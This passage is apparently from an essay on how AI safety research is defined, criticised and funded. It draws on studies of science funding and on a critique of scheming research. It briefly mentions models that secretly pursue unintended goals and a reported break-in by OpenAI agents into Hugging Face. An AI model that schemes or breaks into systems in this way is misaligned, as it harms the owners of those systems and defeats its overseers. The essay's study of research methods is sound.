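How people define the field can make this worse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a discipline's boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult. Researchers on bias and privacy also try to prevent harm from AI, but AI safety researchers often treat their work as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project that aims to reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety. Alignment is a narrower subject, but the two groups could still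 share methods. Adam Gleave told the *Big Picture* interviewer that stopping a model from saying toxic things was a great benchmark for alignment techniques.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper, makes this charge most sharply. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming (when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend) with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Herbert Terrace, who led the best-known attempt, at first thought a chimpanzee called Nim was making sentences in sign language. After studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers' signs.

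Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research could go wrong in the same way if it relies on striking anecdotes and describes models in human terms. A researcher who publishes one alarming transcript out of 1,000 should also describe the other 999 and report how often the model does the same thing when it has nothing to gain. According to Transformer, their paper notes that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the studies it criticises. These authors belong to a community that has long argued that very powerful AI could arrive soon, so they may be too ready to believe evidence of rogue behaviour.

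The paper appeared a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in makes harmful behaviour by AI agents much harder to dismiss, but investigators still had to work out why the agents did it. That requires careful comparisons as much as it did in 2025.

Many insiders accept at least part of the criticism. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, 8 of the 17 experts said the field was too insular, and 4 thought its members deferred too much to a few leading figures. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions, so these numbers don't measure how common such views are in the field.

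Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported much of this criticism and discloses the connection. The article criticises its funder's circle, which counts in its favour, but readers can't know whether the funding affected what it left out.

### What defenders say

For most of its history, the field had few potential collaborators outside its own community. People who agreed that the problem was real could start work on it without arguing the point again with every supervisor and reviewer. They could share an unfinished result with someone they trusted and get useful feedback the same day. If the field had been more open, it might have had better critics, but it might also have had no researchers in 2010.

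Members also disagree a good deal, often in public. Hendrycks runs a well-known AI safety organisation, yet he criticised one of the field's most popular subjects. Seven of the *Big Picture* experts broadly accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time.

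These arguments show that members will criticise one another's methods and predictions, but not whether the community would notice a mistake in something nearly everyone believes. The interviewer acknowledged that all 17 interviewees were at least somewhat convinced that AI was an existential risk, and none came from MIRI, which several of them criticised.

Universities have fashions and cliques too, and one of Transformer's readers doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Biology provides good evidence for this. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied research areas in which a leading scientist had died unexpectedly early. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were especially likely to become highly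 cited. Established groups had apparently discouraged newcomers, even in a large, well-funded science with conventional peer review.

So alignment isn't uniquely closed, but the biology study suggests that closed circles have drawbacks. The case for tolerating them was strongest when hardly anyone else would do the work. It is weaker now that researchers at hundreds of institutions have applied to the UK's Alignment Project and thousands of people want to join training programmes. Other researchers are available to check the field's assumptions if funders will pay them.

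### What money does in biomedicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of its projects on topics that scientists propose, but it also issues calls for research on particular diseases or methods. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) points out that scientists' own preferences may not match what the public needs, which is a reasonable argument for such calls. The calls also make it possible to measure how much funding can change what researchers study.

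*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) compared scientists' earlier work with the topics of several hundred NIH funding calls and estimated how much money it took to get scientists to apply for something different. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* adds that scientists responded much more readily to calls close to their existing work.

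It is less clear how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early draft, according to which a modest shift needed four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting budget of about $330,000 a year. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports a premium of about 65% in its summary of the research. The two figures may refer to shifts of different sizes, and the published abstract gives neither figure.

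ACSH also reports that many scientists went back to their main interests when the money ran out. A donor who wants a lasting change may therefore have to keep paying for it. Still, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, and this benefit may have outweighed the grants' extra cost.

Another approach is to choose a good scientist and let her decide what to study. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared NIH grantees with scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives scientists long appointments and tolerates early failure. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than NIH grantees with similar records, and they explored more new subjects. The institute doesn't choose scientists at random, so some of the difference could come from talent that their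 records didn't show.

### What carries over to alignment

Myers studied people with laboratories, trained staff and years of knowledge about one subject. Someone who has just finished a machine learning course has much less to give up by switching topics. Fellows at MATS work with mentors who have their own research interests, so the programme influences what gets studied when it chooses mentors. By funding such a programme, a funder can change the field without persuading any established researcher to switch.

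Suppose a field has 100 researchers, none of whom works on a certain topic, and it grows by 26% a year, as McAleese's figures for technical staff imply. After three years it has 200 researchers. If half of the newcomers take up the topic, a quarter of the field will be working on it, even if none of the original researchers has switched topics.

The number of funders matters too. A biologist who dislikes one NIH call can propose her own topic to the same agency or apply elsewhere. An independent alignment researcher has fewer choices because Coefficient supplies so much of the philanthropic money. Coefficient's preferences could therefore influence what more researchers study than similar preferences would at one of many equal donors, even if the grants were the same size.

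However, funders can't always get the work they want by offering money. Hardly anyone proposed theory to Max Harms's corrigibility fund, which fits Myers's finding that scientists apply for funding close to their existing work. A donor who wants more theory may have to train theorists first, or pay existing ones enough to leave other subjects.

The Hughes results are encouraging for donors who give experienced alignment researchers several years of unrestricted support. They apply less to newcomers, who have no long record for a funder to judge. They also provide little evidence in favor of six-month grants, because a researcher who must soon apply again can't risk many failures, even if she is free to choose her topic.

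A large donor could test its own influence cheaply by listing ten similar topics it wants to fund, choosing five by lottery to advertise this year, and advertising the others a year later. If many more people start work on the first five than on the other five during that year, including people who never receive a grant, the announcement probably caused the difference. Ten topics would give only a rough answer, but it would be better evidence than anything now available on donors' influence over alignment research.
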